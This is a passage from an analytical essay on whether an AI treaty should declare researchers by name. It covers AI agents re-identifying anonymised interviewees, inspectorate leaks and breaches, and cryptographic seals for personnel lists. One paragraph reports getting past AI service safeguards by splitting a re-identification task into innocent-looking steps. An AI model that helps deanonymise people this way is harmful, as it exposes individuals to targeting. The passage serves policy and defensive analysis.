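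A paper with several authors only narrows the search to that group, but some of the matches were theses, which have a single author. In a seventh case, the scientist's main project still seemed to be under review, but the agent found earlier papers by much the same team. Li expects more of the interviewees to become identifiable as their papers come out. Similarly, a role that identifies no one when it is declared could identify someone a year later.

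Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they could check because the users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed direct identifiers and asked the agent who the user was. It named 226 correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users had never tried to hide, so the agent would probably do worse on people who had. In a larger test that matched forum accounts directly to LinkedIn profiles, the researchers linked 45 percent of the accounts while keeping 99 percent of their matches correct. An older technique linked 0.1 percent of them.

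For a larger test with known answers, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a model write 822 imaginary interviews with real people, based on public web pages about them, and removed the names and other direct identifiers. The five best of fifteen model set-ups identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. Three models that anyone can download identified 15 to 28 percent from their training alone, without searching the web. In six of the set-ups, the answers the model marked as high-confidence were right 89 to 97 percent of the time, so an attacker could often tell which answers to trust.

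Wen and Li also tried standard software that masks the names of people, places and organisations. They ran it on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, and at least one still solved 85 percent of them. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a span of years. A detailed role-level declaration would contain much the same combination. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75 to 34 percent, but a treaty declaration has to be true.

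Safeguards built into AI services would not stop a determined attacker. Li got past them by splitting the task into innocent-looking steps. In Wen and Li's tests, an instruction to protect privacy cut average accuracy to 22 percent, but someone running a downloaded model can leave that instruction out.

These success rates are for people with a lot of information about them online. Across 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's method to the same collection and found 53 interviews that led to one person or a small group. Most of the interviewees were ordinary workers, though, while many leading AI researchers publish under their own names. A declaration entry would be much shorter than an interview, which would protect the covered person, but it would tell an attacker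 which company to search.

### Tracing a laboratory's staff from its papers

An attacker may not need an AI agent if a company credits its staff. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, collected the names of the 223 people credited on the first five papers from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. The research catalogue OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of them and past or present institutions for 201. Zegart and Johnston used these records to trace who had studied or worked abroad and who had returned to China.

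The papers also disclosed contributors' roles. The DeepSeek-V3 paper listed 148 people under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance. The paper on R1, the model that made the company famous, marked 18 of its 194 contributors as "core". Thirty-one people signed all five papers.

In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, the same two researchers added two later papers. The pool had grown to 356 people, but the number named on every paper was still 31. Anyone on all seven papers must have been on the first five, so these are presumably the same 31. A reader with no access to the company could see that its most regular contributors had kept working with it, which is the kind of information inspectors want names to find out.

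Matching people by name also produces mistakes. According to OpenAlex, 15 of the 201 had American posts in 2025, including at a children's hospital and a drug company. Those are unusual employers for people who build language models, so the catalogue may well have merged researchers who share a name. An attacker using the same data could target the wrong person. AI agents make similar errors. Wen and Li found that when the right name was in the search results but the model did not choose it, the model named a specific wrong person about 82 percent of the time.

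### An invented laboratory

Suppose a laboratory declares that it has four people who have led large training runs, without naming them. An attacker reads its papers and finds six candidates, including all four leaders. If the attacker picks one of the six at random, the chance of picking a leader is two in three.

Then one candidate announces that she has left, and the next declaration reports three leaders instead of four. If nothing else has changed, she must have been one of the four. The declaration has identified her without naming her, just as she has lost whatever protection the company gave its staff. If the number had stayed at four, it would have shown that she was not a leader, but the chance that any one of the remaining five was a leader would have risen to 80 percent.

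The table continues the case in which the number fell. It assumes that nobody joins or is promoted into the group.

| What outsiders learn | Declared leaders | Candidates still there | Chance that a remaining candidate is a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First declaration | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| One candidate leaves and the number falls | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| A second leaves and the number stays the same | 3 | 4 | 75% |
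| A third leaves and the number stays the same | 3 | 3 | 100% |

By the end, the attacker knows who all four leaders are. Three of them did nothing to expose themselves. Their colleagues' departures exposed them by ruling out everyone else.

This method is less reliable in real laboratories. If Northmere promoted someone to lead a training run in the month the first candidate left, the number would stay at four and the attacker would wrongly rule her out. A leader who had never signed a paper would also make the calculation unreliable. But an attacker who can compare old and new declarations learns much more than one who sees a single declaration, even if the declarations contain only numbers.

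### Ranges, pooling and delay

One remedy is to declare a range instead of an exact number. The chemical treaty does this for production of the chemicals on its third list: a plant reports whether it made 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000 tonnes, or an amount in a higher range. American rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, use the same ranges. If Northmere declared "one to five" leaders, nobody could see the fall from four to three. But a laboratory that went from six leaders to five would move into a lower range, and an attacker could draw the same conclusion as before.

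The drawback of declaring ranges is that three of Northmere's four leaders could join a secret project without changing the declaration. Ranges suit the chemical treaty better because their boundaries match what inspectors need to know. A plant must be declared if it makes more than 30 tonnes of a chemical, and it can be inspected if it makes more than 200. The equivalent boundary for AI might be the size of the smallest team that could run a banned project. If automation reduces that to ten people, the ranges would have to be so narrow that they would hide very little.

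Pooling several laboratories' declarations does little to hide who their leaders are. If five laboratories like Northmere declare a combined 20 leaders and have 30 public candidates, a guess that any one candidate is a leader is still right two times in three. Pooling mainly hides changes, because with 30 candidates, several people may leave and others may be promoted in the same year, so an observer could learn little about any one of them from a fall from 20 to 19. But inspectors would not know which laboratory had lost someone, and hiring at one could conceal losses at another. The chemical treaty requires national totals in addition to declarations for individual plants, so inspectors do not have to rely on the totals alone.

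Both treaties already allow delayed reporting. The biological forms are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*. On that timetable, a departure on 2 January would not appear for more than 15 months. An attacker would then see a whole year's changes at once and might be unable to tell them apart. Delay would not protect a leader who stayed in the same post, though, and it could give a secret project more than a year's head start. Under the chemical treaty, states may declare past production up to 90 days after the end of the year, but for plants covered by the rules for the third list they must also declare planned production 60 days before the year begins. A personnel declaration could likewise combine late reports of departures with early notice of new teams.

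These remedies would hinder inspectors less if only outsiders received the vaguer figures. Under the chemical treaty, other governments can already ask for a list of declared plants with their addresses and chemicals, but the text does not entitle them to the production ranges that the inspectorate receives. An AI agreement could give inspectors exact, current numbers and other states a delayed range. This would work only if the inspectorate kept the exact numbers to itself, but the MIRI draft would require it to pass them to Washington and Beijing.

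### What a named list would still add

A named declaration generally adds very little risk for people whose employer has already publicly marked them as core contributors, because outsiders can easily identify them. It can add more risk at Northmere, where the papers leave outsiders with some doubt.

Suppose an attacker is willing to act on a guess and can reach only one person. If the declaration lists only roles, each of the six original candidates has a one in six chance of being the victim. Naming the four leaders raises each leader's chance by half, to one in four, but removes the risk to the two colleagues whom the attacker might have mistaken for them.

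Some attackers would not act on a guess. A government considering killing an engineer in a rival nuclear power would probably want to be more than 67 percent sure, and an official list would give it much better evidence. Papers show who worked on models that a company chose to describe, sometimes years ago, whereas a declaration shows whom the host state considers important now. Recruiters would need that confirmation less because messaging the wrong person does them almost no harm.

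Names would add the most risk for people who leave few public traces. In Wen and Li's tests, models identified the person 91 percent of the time once the right name appeared in a search result, but the best set-up found that name for only 53 percent of the interviews. An engineer who signs no papers and has no public profile may be hard to tell apart from hundreds of colleagues. A role-level declaration would hide her among them unless her role was very unusual or the numbers changed when she left, so it could greatly reduce *n*, the chance that her entry gives an attacker new information. Inspectors would also struggle to find her without a name, and she may be the kind of person a secret project would want to hire.

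## How well international inspectors have kept secrets

The earlier example of three AI workers assumed a one in five chance, *q*, that a foreign intelligence service would obtain the personnel declaration within ten years. That number was illustrative, but the record of international inspectorates, which have held states' secrets for decades, helps show whether it was reasonable. Intelligence services and hackers have breached them several times. None of the known breaches seems to have exposed a state's list of its own scientists, though one exposed the contact details of experts who worked with the IAEA.

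### The rules and the penalties

Iran quoted most of the IAEA's secrecy rules in a long complaint about leaks, which the agency reprinted in *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the treaty that lets inspectors in, the agency must take "every precaution" to protect confidential information. It may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except that it may give its 35-nation Board of Governors specific information where necessary, and staff may see what their duties require. The agency must also ask for as little information as it can. If Iran considers a facility's design especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study the documents in Iran without taking a copy to Vienna.

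The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it, requires a "stringent regime" against disclosure, including procedures for dealing with breaches. Staff must keep confidential information secret even after they leave.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, with sections on handling information, staff conduct, sensitive sites and breaches. The inspectorate, the OPCW, grades documents by sensitivity and must give a state 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see that state's confidential information. Employees sign secrecy agreements that bind them until five years after they leave. A special commission settles disputes between states and the OPCW over breaches of confidentiality. Iran asked the IAEA to consider creating a similar commission.

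The penalties for leaking are weak compared with those for betraying a national secret. An inspectorate can discipline or dismiss an employee, but it has no courts or prisons. Its officials usually have immunity for their official acts, so a government that wants to prosecute one may first need the inspectorate to waive that immunity. The chemical treaty allows a waiver in serious cases, but it exempts the OPCW from liability for what its staff disclose, so a scientist whose name got out could not expect compensation from the organization.

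### American intelligence and the Iraq inspections

The best-documented infiltration of an inspectorate was by a government that supported it. In the 1990s UNSCOM, the UN commission disarming Iraq, borrowed experts and equipment from member states. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that several American technicians who looked after its remote cameras worked for US intelligence. For three years, American agencies used these technical teams as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The messages they collected were useful to military planners but had little to do with banned weapons.

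According to Gellman's sources, UNSCOM's successive heads, Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler, were not told. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the equipment apart and should have noticed anything odd. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny the story.

UNSCOM also ran its own eavesdropping operation to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. TIME reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, persuaded Israel's Mossad to supply equipment for it. Because the people hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, the inspectors learned a great deal about his security. Ritter said his team would "dump" anything related to Saddam's personal safety, according to a news report archived by Global Policy Forum. He also said the United States took over the operation in March 1998, after which UNSCOM could hardly have guaranteed what happened to such information.

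After the air strikes that December, Iraq refused to let the inspectors back. The press revealed the spying over the following three months, which certainly hurt UNSCOM, but it had already lost its access. An article archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999) goes further, arguing that the revelations ended UNSCOM and that Washington had wanted the intelligence for future bombing. It also says that France and Russia used inspectors as spies.

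The Americans collected secret intelligence from Iraq by posing as UNSCOM's helpers, and nothing suggests that they needed to steal UNSCOM's files. But the case is worrying for an AI inspectorate, which would have to borrow engineers from the few countries that have them. American officials told Gellman that they had considered how exposure of the operation would damage arms control, and went ahead because the stakes were high and discovery seemed unlikely. A government that feared a rival was about to build superintelligence might well reason the same way.

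### Iran's copies of IAEA documents

Inspected states also have reasons to spy on inspectors. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) described Iranian files showing that officials had obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials credited "intelligence methods" with obtaining the reports. They wrote notes on them and discussed how to respond, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors came. Israel had taken the files from Iran in 2018, and its prime minister published some of them a few days after the article appeared, according to AFP's *Israel accuses Iran of stealing documents from UN nuclear watchdog* (2022).

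Israel is an interested party, but the IAEA later made a similar charge. In May 2025 it told member states that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. According to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said this dated back "a few years". He said the documents were not Iranian papers that Israel had seized and passed on, and mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments. It is unclear whether he was describing the thefts of 2004 to 2006 or a later one. In a reply published by the IAEA, Iran called the charge slander and said the agency had shown no proof.

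The documents included questions that inspectors planned to ask, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025). A host state already has the list it wrote, but reading the inspectors' plans could give it weeks to prepare or frighten the people they meant to interview. Iraq's government, by contrast, had to wait for the invitations. An inspectorate therefore has to protect its interview plans at least as carefully as the declaration.

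### The theft of 2012 and the attempt of 2018

On 25 November 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo published stolen contact details for more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA. It urged them to sign a petition for an investigation of Israel's nuclear programme. It also threatened to release more personal information if the killing of Iranians linked to the nuclear programme continued, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. Four Iranian scientists had been killed by then, so the leak looks like retaliation against people who had nothing to do with the killings.

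The IAEA confirmed that the details came from an old server. A spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2012) that the agency had shut the server down some time before and was already working on its possible weaknesses. Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012), a post on a blog by weapons experts, notes that nobody had wiped the server. Four days after the first release, Parastoo published more agency data, which officials also confirmed, according to Recorded Future, a security company. Nobody seems to have reported an attack on any of the experts whose details were released.

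An email address is much less sensitive than an entry in a personnel declaration, and the server probably did not hold the IAEA's most secret files. But the breach exposed named experts to a group with a grievance, through a copy that the agency no longer used. If inspectors updated a declaration every year, such old copies would accumulate.

The OPCW faced a more serious threat in April 2018, when Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers near its headquarters in The Hague trying to break into its network. The Dutch expelled them. The OPCW was then working on two cases that directly concerned Russia, the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England and a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Russia called the trip routine. Nothing suggests that the team obtained any documents, but it was the Dutch who stopped it, not the OPCW. An inspectorate with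 a few hundred staff depends heavily on its host country to detect foreign spies.

### Leaks from diplomats and staff

The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran reach the press almost as soon as the agency circulates them. Reporters had seen one on the day it came out in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* (2025). PBS reported the contents of another in February 2026, and *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (Liechtenstein, 2026) described a third that June. Iran complained about such leaks as early as September 2005. In 2021, Iran said that more than 1,000 people had accounts on the website where the agency posts such reports, including some who no longer worked at their country's mission.

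These leaks matter less than one might expect from their number. The reports are summaries for governments, and the Board often publishes them anyway. A restricted report of 3 September 2025, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), became public after eight days. The leaks are weak evidence of how safe inspectors' internal files are. They show that a document sent to every member state will not stay secret. Diplomats can also pass on names, as they did with Asghar Hashemitabar's in 2011.

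Staff also leak on principle. In 2019, internal OPCW papers on the Douma attack became public, showing that some of the organisation's experts disagreed with its findings. Investigators concluded that two former inspectors had broken the confidentiality rules. An employee who thought a register of scientists was unjust might similarly publish part of it to prove that it existed, with no wish to help an assassin.

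Inspectors can also make mistakes. In May 2025, two inspectors accidentally took pages describing the inside of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna. The agency returned the pages twelve days after the inspection. It said that they did not compromise the plant's security and that the incident did not breach confidentiality. Iran disagreed and withdrew its approval of both inspectors. A page of names could do more harm in twelve days, because anyone who saw it could photograph it.

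### Whether governments do better

A list that a state kept at home for inspectors to read there could still be stolen. Governments have lost personnel records on a much larger scale than any international inspectorate is known to have. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which kept records on federal employees, announced that hackers had stolen data from background checks on about 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of them had never applied for a check and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. The forms covered relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, all of which help someone trying to recruit or blackmail a person. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints.

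American officials suspected China, which denied that its government was responsible. The stolen files do not seem to have appeared in public, which would fit a theft by an intelligence service. Much of the data was stolen months before anyone noticed.

Even people who were not in the files were at risk. *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA withdrew several officers from the American embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The CIA kept its own personnel records, so someone could have looked for its officers by checking which embassy staff were missing from the stolen State Department files. A personnel declaration that left out a few especially secret AI engineers could expose them in the same way to a spy who also had the company's staff directory.

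Israel and Iran have also had trouble keeping secrets, as the theft of Iran's nuclear archive showed. When Iran's intelligence minister announced his 189 Israeli names, he also claimed to have a full staff list for Israel's nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynet, he said that Israelis had handed over the material for money or out of hatred for their prime minister. There is better evidence that Iranian-linked hackers have published personal data about other Israelis. The New Arab's *Iranian hack leaks data on Israeli soldiers, intelligence officers* (2025) reports that the group Handala released thousands of résumés of people who had served in the military, some in elite or intelligence units, with phone numbers and home addresses. Recorded Future (2026) attributes Handala to Iran's intelligence ministry.

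An Iranian-linked group also posted the names, photographs and contact details of ten senior defence engineers and offered $10,000 for information on their whereabouts, according to Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers expose personal details of senior Israeli defense-industry employees*. The group may have collected the details from public sources, which a state cannot prevent by securing its own list.

Inspectors usually need their own record, so in practice both they and the host state would hold a copy of the list. Every extra copy adds to the risk. If each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of losing the list within ten years, the chance that at least one loses it is about 10 percent with two holders and about 19 percent with four. The MIRI draft would have at least three holders: the treaty's technical body, Washington and Beijing.

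### Breaches that nobody hears about

Stolen information can go unnoticed because the original stays in place and a successful spy keeps quiet. The secret American operation in Iraq began in the mid-1990s and became public in 1999. Iran obtained IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006, and the public learned of this in 2022 only because Israel had stolen Iran's files.

Foreign governments may know a secret long before the public does. Gellman reports that an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed signs of the American eavesdropping and told Tehran. Britain intercepted the message and in May 1997 asked the Americans what was going on. So at least two foreign governments suspected something almost two years before newspapers reported it.

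Some public claims of breaches are also exaggerated. Iran has accused the IAEA, without proof, of giving scientists' names to Israel, and Iran and Israel each benefit when the other appears to have stolen secrets. But it is easier to discount a false accusation than to discover a successful theft, so there have probably been more breaches than are publicly known.

### Why names are harder to protect

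A list of two thousand names, each with an employer and a line about the person's skills, would fit in one email, and an employee could memorise the twenty most important. Anyone could understand the list, whereas a thief who stole the drawings of a centrifuge plant would need an engineer to interpret them.

Names also stay useful for a long time. By contrast, the IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, because an older figure no longer shows that a state hasn't diverted any. A state that learns its site plans were stolen can move equipment or change the locks, but few scientists would agree to change their career and appearance. A list of the Amad Plan's staff stolen when the project wound down in 2003 would still have been a good guide to whom Israel wanted to kill in 2025. The OPCW's secrecy agreements lapse five years after an employee leaves, which would be far too soon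 for such a list.

### A rough range for *q*

Even so, the IAEA seems to have kept secrets well for decades. It has inspected nuclear plants under general rules since the 1960s, and the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints a system that dates from 1965. The agency has collected design information and nuclear material accounts from many countries, and very little of the detail has become public. Many people handle this information. By Iran's count, 125 inspectors worked in the agency's Iran office alone at the end of 2024.

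Iran's complaint is some of the best evidence in the agency's favour. Iran wrote it ten weeks after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, when it had every reason to list the agency's worst failures. It objected to detailed reports, early press leaks, careless website access and a former official whom it accused of talking too much. It did not allege that anyone had stolen inspectors' working files or leaked a scientist's name. But most countries' reactor data would interest few spies, so decades without a known theft are weaker evidence of good security than they seem. A register of leading AI engineers would attract the kind of spying that Iraq and Iran did.

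Since 1990 the IAEA, the OPCW and the two UN inspectorates for Iraq have operated for a combined total of a little over 80 years. Outsiders are known to have infiltrated them or obtained confidential records three times, in the cases of UNSCOM, the copies Iran obtained and the 2012 server breach. A crude calculation from that rate gives an inspectorate about a 30 percent chance of at least one breach in ten years. If only half of all breaches ever become known, the chance is about 50 percent. If it is also true that only half of breaches reach the list, the chance that the list is exposed is about 30 percent. Three cases are too few to support a firmer estimate, and the UNSCOM case involved no known theft of files.

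| Who wants the list | How they would get it | Rough *q* over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A government entitled to it under the treaty | The inspectorate hands it over | 1 |
| A first-rate intelligence service with no such right | Theft or an insider | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| A lone attacker or small group | Someone publishes it | A few percent |

The last figure is mostly a guess. The 2012 release is the only clear case of hackers publishing a list of experts from an inspectorate, and the details it exposed were not part of a declaration. The range for an intelligence service includes the one in five assumed earlier. If the other two numbers in the formula stay the same, that range would put the added risk of assassination over ten years between about 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 330 for the vital engineer unknown outside her company.

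## Ways to declare names without revealing them

If a first-rate intelligence service has even a one in ten chance of stealing a list from inspectors within ten years, a host state may want to show inspectors the names without handing over the list. It could let them read the list under supervision, or lock it so that no single holder can open it. It could also give them a short code that commits it to the list's contents, then reveal names one at a time.

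### Reading rooms

The simplest method is to keep the list in a room in the host state and let inspectors read it there. IAEA inspectors may already have to study the design of sensitive plants this way. Under Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer planning a large AI training run would likewise give inspectors supervised access to its code and data, with a log of who read what and protection against copying. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building. Article IX, which covers researchers, has no such rule, but negotiators could adapt the one in Article IV. Two named inspectors might read the list without their phones, and officials might check their notes for names.

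Reading rooms make cross-checking slower because inspectors would have to bring payrolls and other records to the room to compare them with the list. The host state could also see from the log which entries they had looked at, unless they paged through the whole list on every visit. Readers could still memorise the most important names. Giving each reader a different part of the list would reduce this risk, but nobody would then see all of it.

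Intelligence agencies that share secrets often follow a "third party rule", under which the recipient may not pass anything on without the supplying agency's permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that their treaty's research division might adapt such practices. But a rule that let China decide who could see the names it declares would contradict Article X, under which everything the technical body receives goes to both the United States and China.

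### Splitting the key

A host state could also encrypt the list and divide the key among several custodians. A method known since 1979 does this so that one custodian's share reveals nothing about the key. Suppose the key is the number 7. The state draws a straight line that has height 7 at zero, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each custodian a different point on it. The first gets (1, 10) and the second gets (2, 13). Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single custodian cannot tell which one the state drew. Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and find the 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. The state can require three custodians instead of two by using a parabola instead of a line.

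The table assumes four custodians, each with an independent 5 percent chance of losing what it holds within ten years.

| What each custodian holds | Chance that a thief can read the list | Refusals needed to block an opening |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy | 19% | 4 |
| A share, any two of which open the list | 1.4% | 3 |
| A share, any three of which open the list | 0.05% | 2 |
| A share, all four needed | 0.0006% | 1 |

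The lowest figures understate the risk, because custodians are likely to use similar software, and one flaw could expose several shares. The full key also exists in one place whenever custodians combine their shares. The host state also has its own records of its staff. If those have a 5 percent chance of leaking, splitting the inspectors' copy cannot bring the total risk below 5 percent.

### Codes in place of names

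A coded identity would let inspectors follow a person from one post to the next, which a declaration of roles alone does not. The host state gives each covered person a code, such as K-613, and uses it in every declaration. If K-613 appears at two laboratories in the same week, inspectors know that the state has counted one person twice, and if the code disappears from the declarations, they can ask why.

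*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a similar "passport" for each warhead. Every new record contains a code computed from the previous one, so if a state later rewrote part of a warhead's history, the codes would no longer match. Perry and Zhukov argue that a state has good reason to keep its warhead database accurate, since it needs to know where its own weapons are. Companies likewise need accurate payrolls, though a secret project could pay people through another employer.

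The drawback of keeping the same code for each person is that it reveals a career, which is much easier to recognise than a single job. Five hundred people might share a declared role, but perhaps only five of them left one laboratory in March and joined another in May, and a third move would probably narrow the list to one. Many people publish those dates on professional networking sites. Once an outsider has matched a name to a code, every later declaration shows where that person works. The state could issue new codes every few years, but inspectors would then lose track of people unless somebody they trusted kept a record matching old codes to new ones.

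### How a seal works

A *sealed declaration* fixes the contents of a list but keeps them hidden until the state reveals them. It relies on a *hash function*, which turns any text into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. A computer can calculate the code almost instantly, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code. The only known practical way to recover the text from the code is to guess texts and hash them until one matches.

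A state could hash each name and give inspectors the hashes. When it later revealed a name, the inspectors would hash it and check for a match. But hashing alone hides almost nothing, because names are easy to guess. An attacker with the hashes could collect 20,000 names from AI papers, hash them all and look for matches. A laptop can compute millions of hashes a second, so hashing those names would take a fraction of a second.

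Adding personal details to a name before hashing it does little to protect it. Combining 20,000 names with 100 employers and every birth date in a fifty-year period gives about 37 billion possibilities. A good graphics card can compute about ten billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in about four seconds.

The remedy is to add a different secret random number to each entry before hashing it:

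code = H(random number, name, employer, post)

If the random number has 128 bits, it can take about 3.4 × 10^38 values. A machine testing a billion billion values per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all for a single name. Programmers call such a number a salt. Websites often store salts next to the passwords they protect, but here the state must keep each salt secret until it opens that entry.

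An agreement would need to specify long random numbers and full-length codes. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives a worked example with missile silos that uses neither, which is fine for an illustration. Each random number has only ten digits, so 300 possible silos give three trillion combinations, which the same graphics card could test in five minutes. The report also cuts each code to eight characters, presumably to fit it on the page. With codes that short, a dishonest state could usually find a random number that made an entry fit a different silo.

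### Proving that one name was on the list

A state with 1,024 entries could combine their codes into one, using a structure called a *Merkle tree*, instead of handing over all 1,024. It would hash the codes in pairs to get 512 new codes, hash those in pairs to get 256, and continue until, after ten rounds, a single code called the root is left. The state can safely publish the root.

To prove that entry 613 was on the list, the state reveals that entry, its random number and ten other codes, one from each round. Inspectors hash the entry with its random number, combine the result with the first code, hash again, and repeat with the remaining codes. If the final result matches the published root, the entry was part of the original list. Changing even one letter of the entry would produce a different result.

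The ten codes reveal nothing useful about the other 1,023 entries, because each of those has its own random number. A list twice as long would need only one more code. A state with 900 covered people could fill the other 124 places with dummy entries to hide how many people it had declared.

### The escrow for North Korea

Arms control researchers developed these seals for weapons. Perry traces the idea to a 2005 US National Academies study, which described hashing as a way to exchange full declarations of nuclear stockpiles and reveal them gradually. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) looked for ways to persuade states to declare their warheads early. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) presented a complete design,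 with North Korea as the example.

The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start of talks. North Korea had reason to fear that this would give the Americans a target list if the talks collapsed. Philippe and colleagues write that with the escrow, North Korean diplomats could arrive with one code on a piece of paper. The code would commit them to a complete declaration, and they could then reveal the sites one by one as the talks progressed.

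The design also covers places where there is nothing to declare. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points over the country and give each point its own entry in the tree, containing either a sealed description of a site or a sealed statement that no site is there. If American intelligence suspects a site in a valley, the United States can name the coordinates, and North Korea can prove whether it declared a site at that point. If it did, both sides wait for the planned inspection; otherwise, inspectors make a special visit. The simpler tree with 1,024 entries can prove that someone is on the list but not that she is missing from it, because her entry could be anywhere in the tree.

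A person's place in the tree could come from their national identity number. A tree with 31 rounds has more than 2.1 billion places, enough for every citizen of China. It would take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Inspectors could then ask about any citizen and get a yes-or-no answer they could check. Foreign employees would need a separate set of numbers.

Philippe and colleagues include two other features that would suit a list of people. Inspectors supply a random number, which goes into every entry and proves that the state sealed the list after receiving the number. The state can also seal an entry in layers. The outer layer might give an engineer's name and employer. An inner layer might give her skills and past projects, and the state would open it only if inspectors needed it.

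### Work since 2019

Later researchers have tried to make seals work between states that barely cooperate. In 2023, Russia suspended data exchanges under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Patton and Podvig propose that a state, acting alone, publish sealed entries for its empty missile silos. Twice a year, it would open entries drawn at random and show by satellite that one of those silos was empty. The random numbers could come from a public service at the University of Chile that uses earthquake readings and data from Santiago's public transport. They calculate that ten years of draws would reveal 20 empty silos. But each draw opens two entries, to guard against a state listing one silo twice, so the number could be nearer 40.

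Perry's system for warheads goes further and uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a state prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. A state could prove that each recorded movement of a warhead obeyed the treaty's rules without revealing where the warhead was. With a list of people, a state could prove that no one appeared twice. The system also combines American and Russian hash functions, so it stays secure as long as one of them does. Its developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

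*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists cryptographic escrow as one tool for AI agreements. But nobody seems to have published or tested a design for sealing a list of scientists.

### From a sealed list to an interview

Suppose a country has 900 covered people. In January the inspectorate sends its random number. The state writes an entry with each person's name, employer, post and code, adds the random numbers, and seals the list in a tree with 1,024 places. It gives the root to the inspectorate and every other member of the agreement, none of whom can learn a name from it. The state also declares each person's role and where they work, identifying them only by code.

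In June, K-613 is missing from every laboratory's declaration, including her own. The state had declared her as the leader of a large training run, so the inspectorate challenges entry 613. The agreement allows only two people to see an opened name: the inspector who will lead the interview and a colleague who checks the mathematics. They go to a reading room in the capital, where an official gives them a sheet with the entry, its random number and ten codes. They enter these into a laptop that both sides have examined and that never leaves the room. The last of eleven hashes matches the root from January.

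The inspectors now know that the state chose this name at least five months earlier, so it cannot have replaced her last week with a colleague who has rehearsed a story. They interview her the next day, check her passport and ask where she has been. She says she left to start a company, and they visit its office. In their report to headquarters, they write "K-613, absence explained" and leave out her name.

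The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections of sites to 20 a year in any one country. If the same limit applied to names, inspectors would learn at most 200 of the 900 in ten years, and a spy who then stole everything the inspectorate knew would get at most 22 percent of the list. If inspectors were no more likely to ask about the vital engineer unknown outside her company than about anyone else, this would cut her added risk of assassination from about 1 in 830 to about 1 in 3,750. They would probably be more likely to ask about her, however, because her role is the kind that interests them.

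There must be a limit on how many entries inspectors can open, because without one they could soon rebuild the whole list. The state must also guard its file of names and random numbers as closely as it would a plain list.

### Why a seal cannot show that a list is complete

A seal proves that a state has not altered its list, but not that the list is complete. To find omissions, inspectors need names from other sources. If the state left out a tenth of its experts and inspectors asked about 20 experts chosen at random, they would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one omission. In practice the chance would be lower, because inspectors would get most of their names from published papers, and a state that wanted to hide people would start with those who had published nothing.

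When inspectors ask about a name, the state also learns that they have heard of that person, which could endanger a source. A cryptographic method called *private set intersection* partly solves this problem by letting inspectors find out which names are on both their list and the state's without showing their own. The state would have to prove that it was using the list it had sealed, and inspectors would still need a limit on how many names they could test.

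When inspectors have a code but no name, they could hide their suspicions more simply by choosing most entries in a private lottery and adding the few that worried them. If they made twenty requests, the state could not tell which were deliberate. If all the interviews lasted equally long, the state could not learn anything from their length either. This would address one of the fears that led Iraqi scientists to refuse private interviews. But inspectors would have to question many people they did not suspect, and two more people would learn each of those names.

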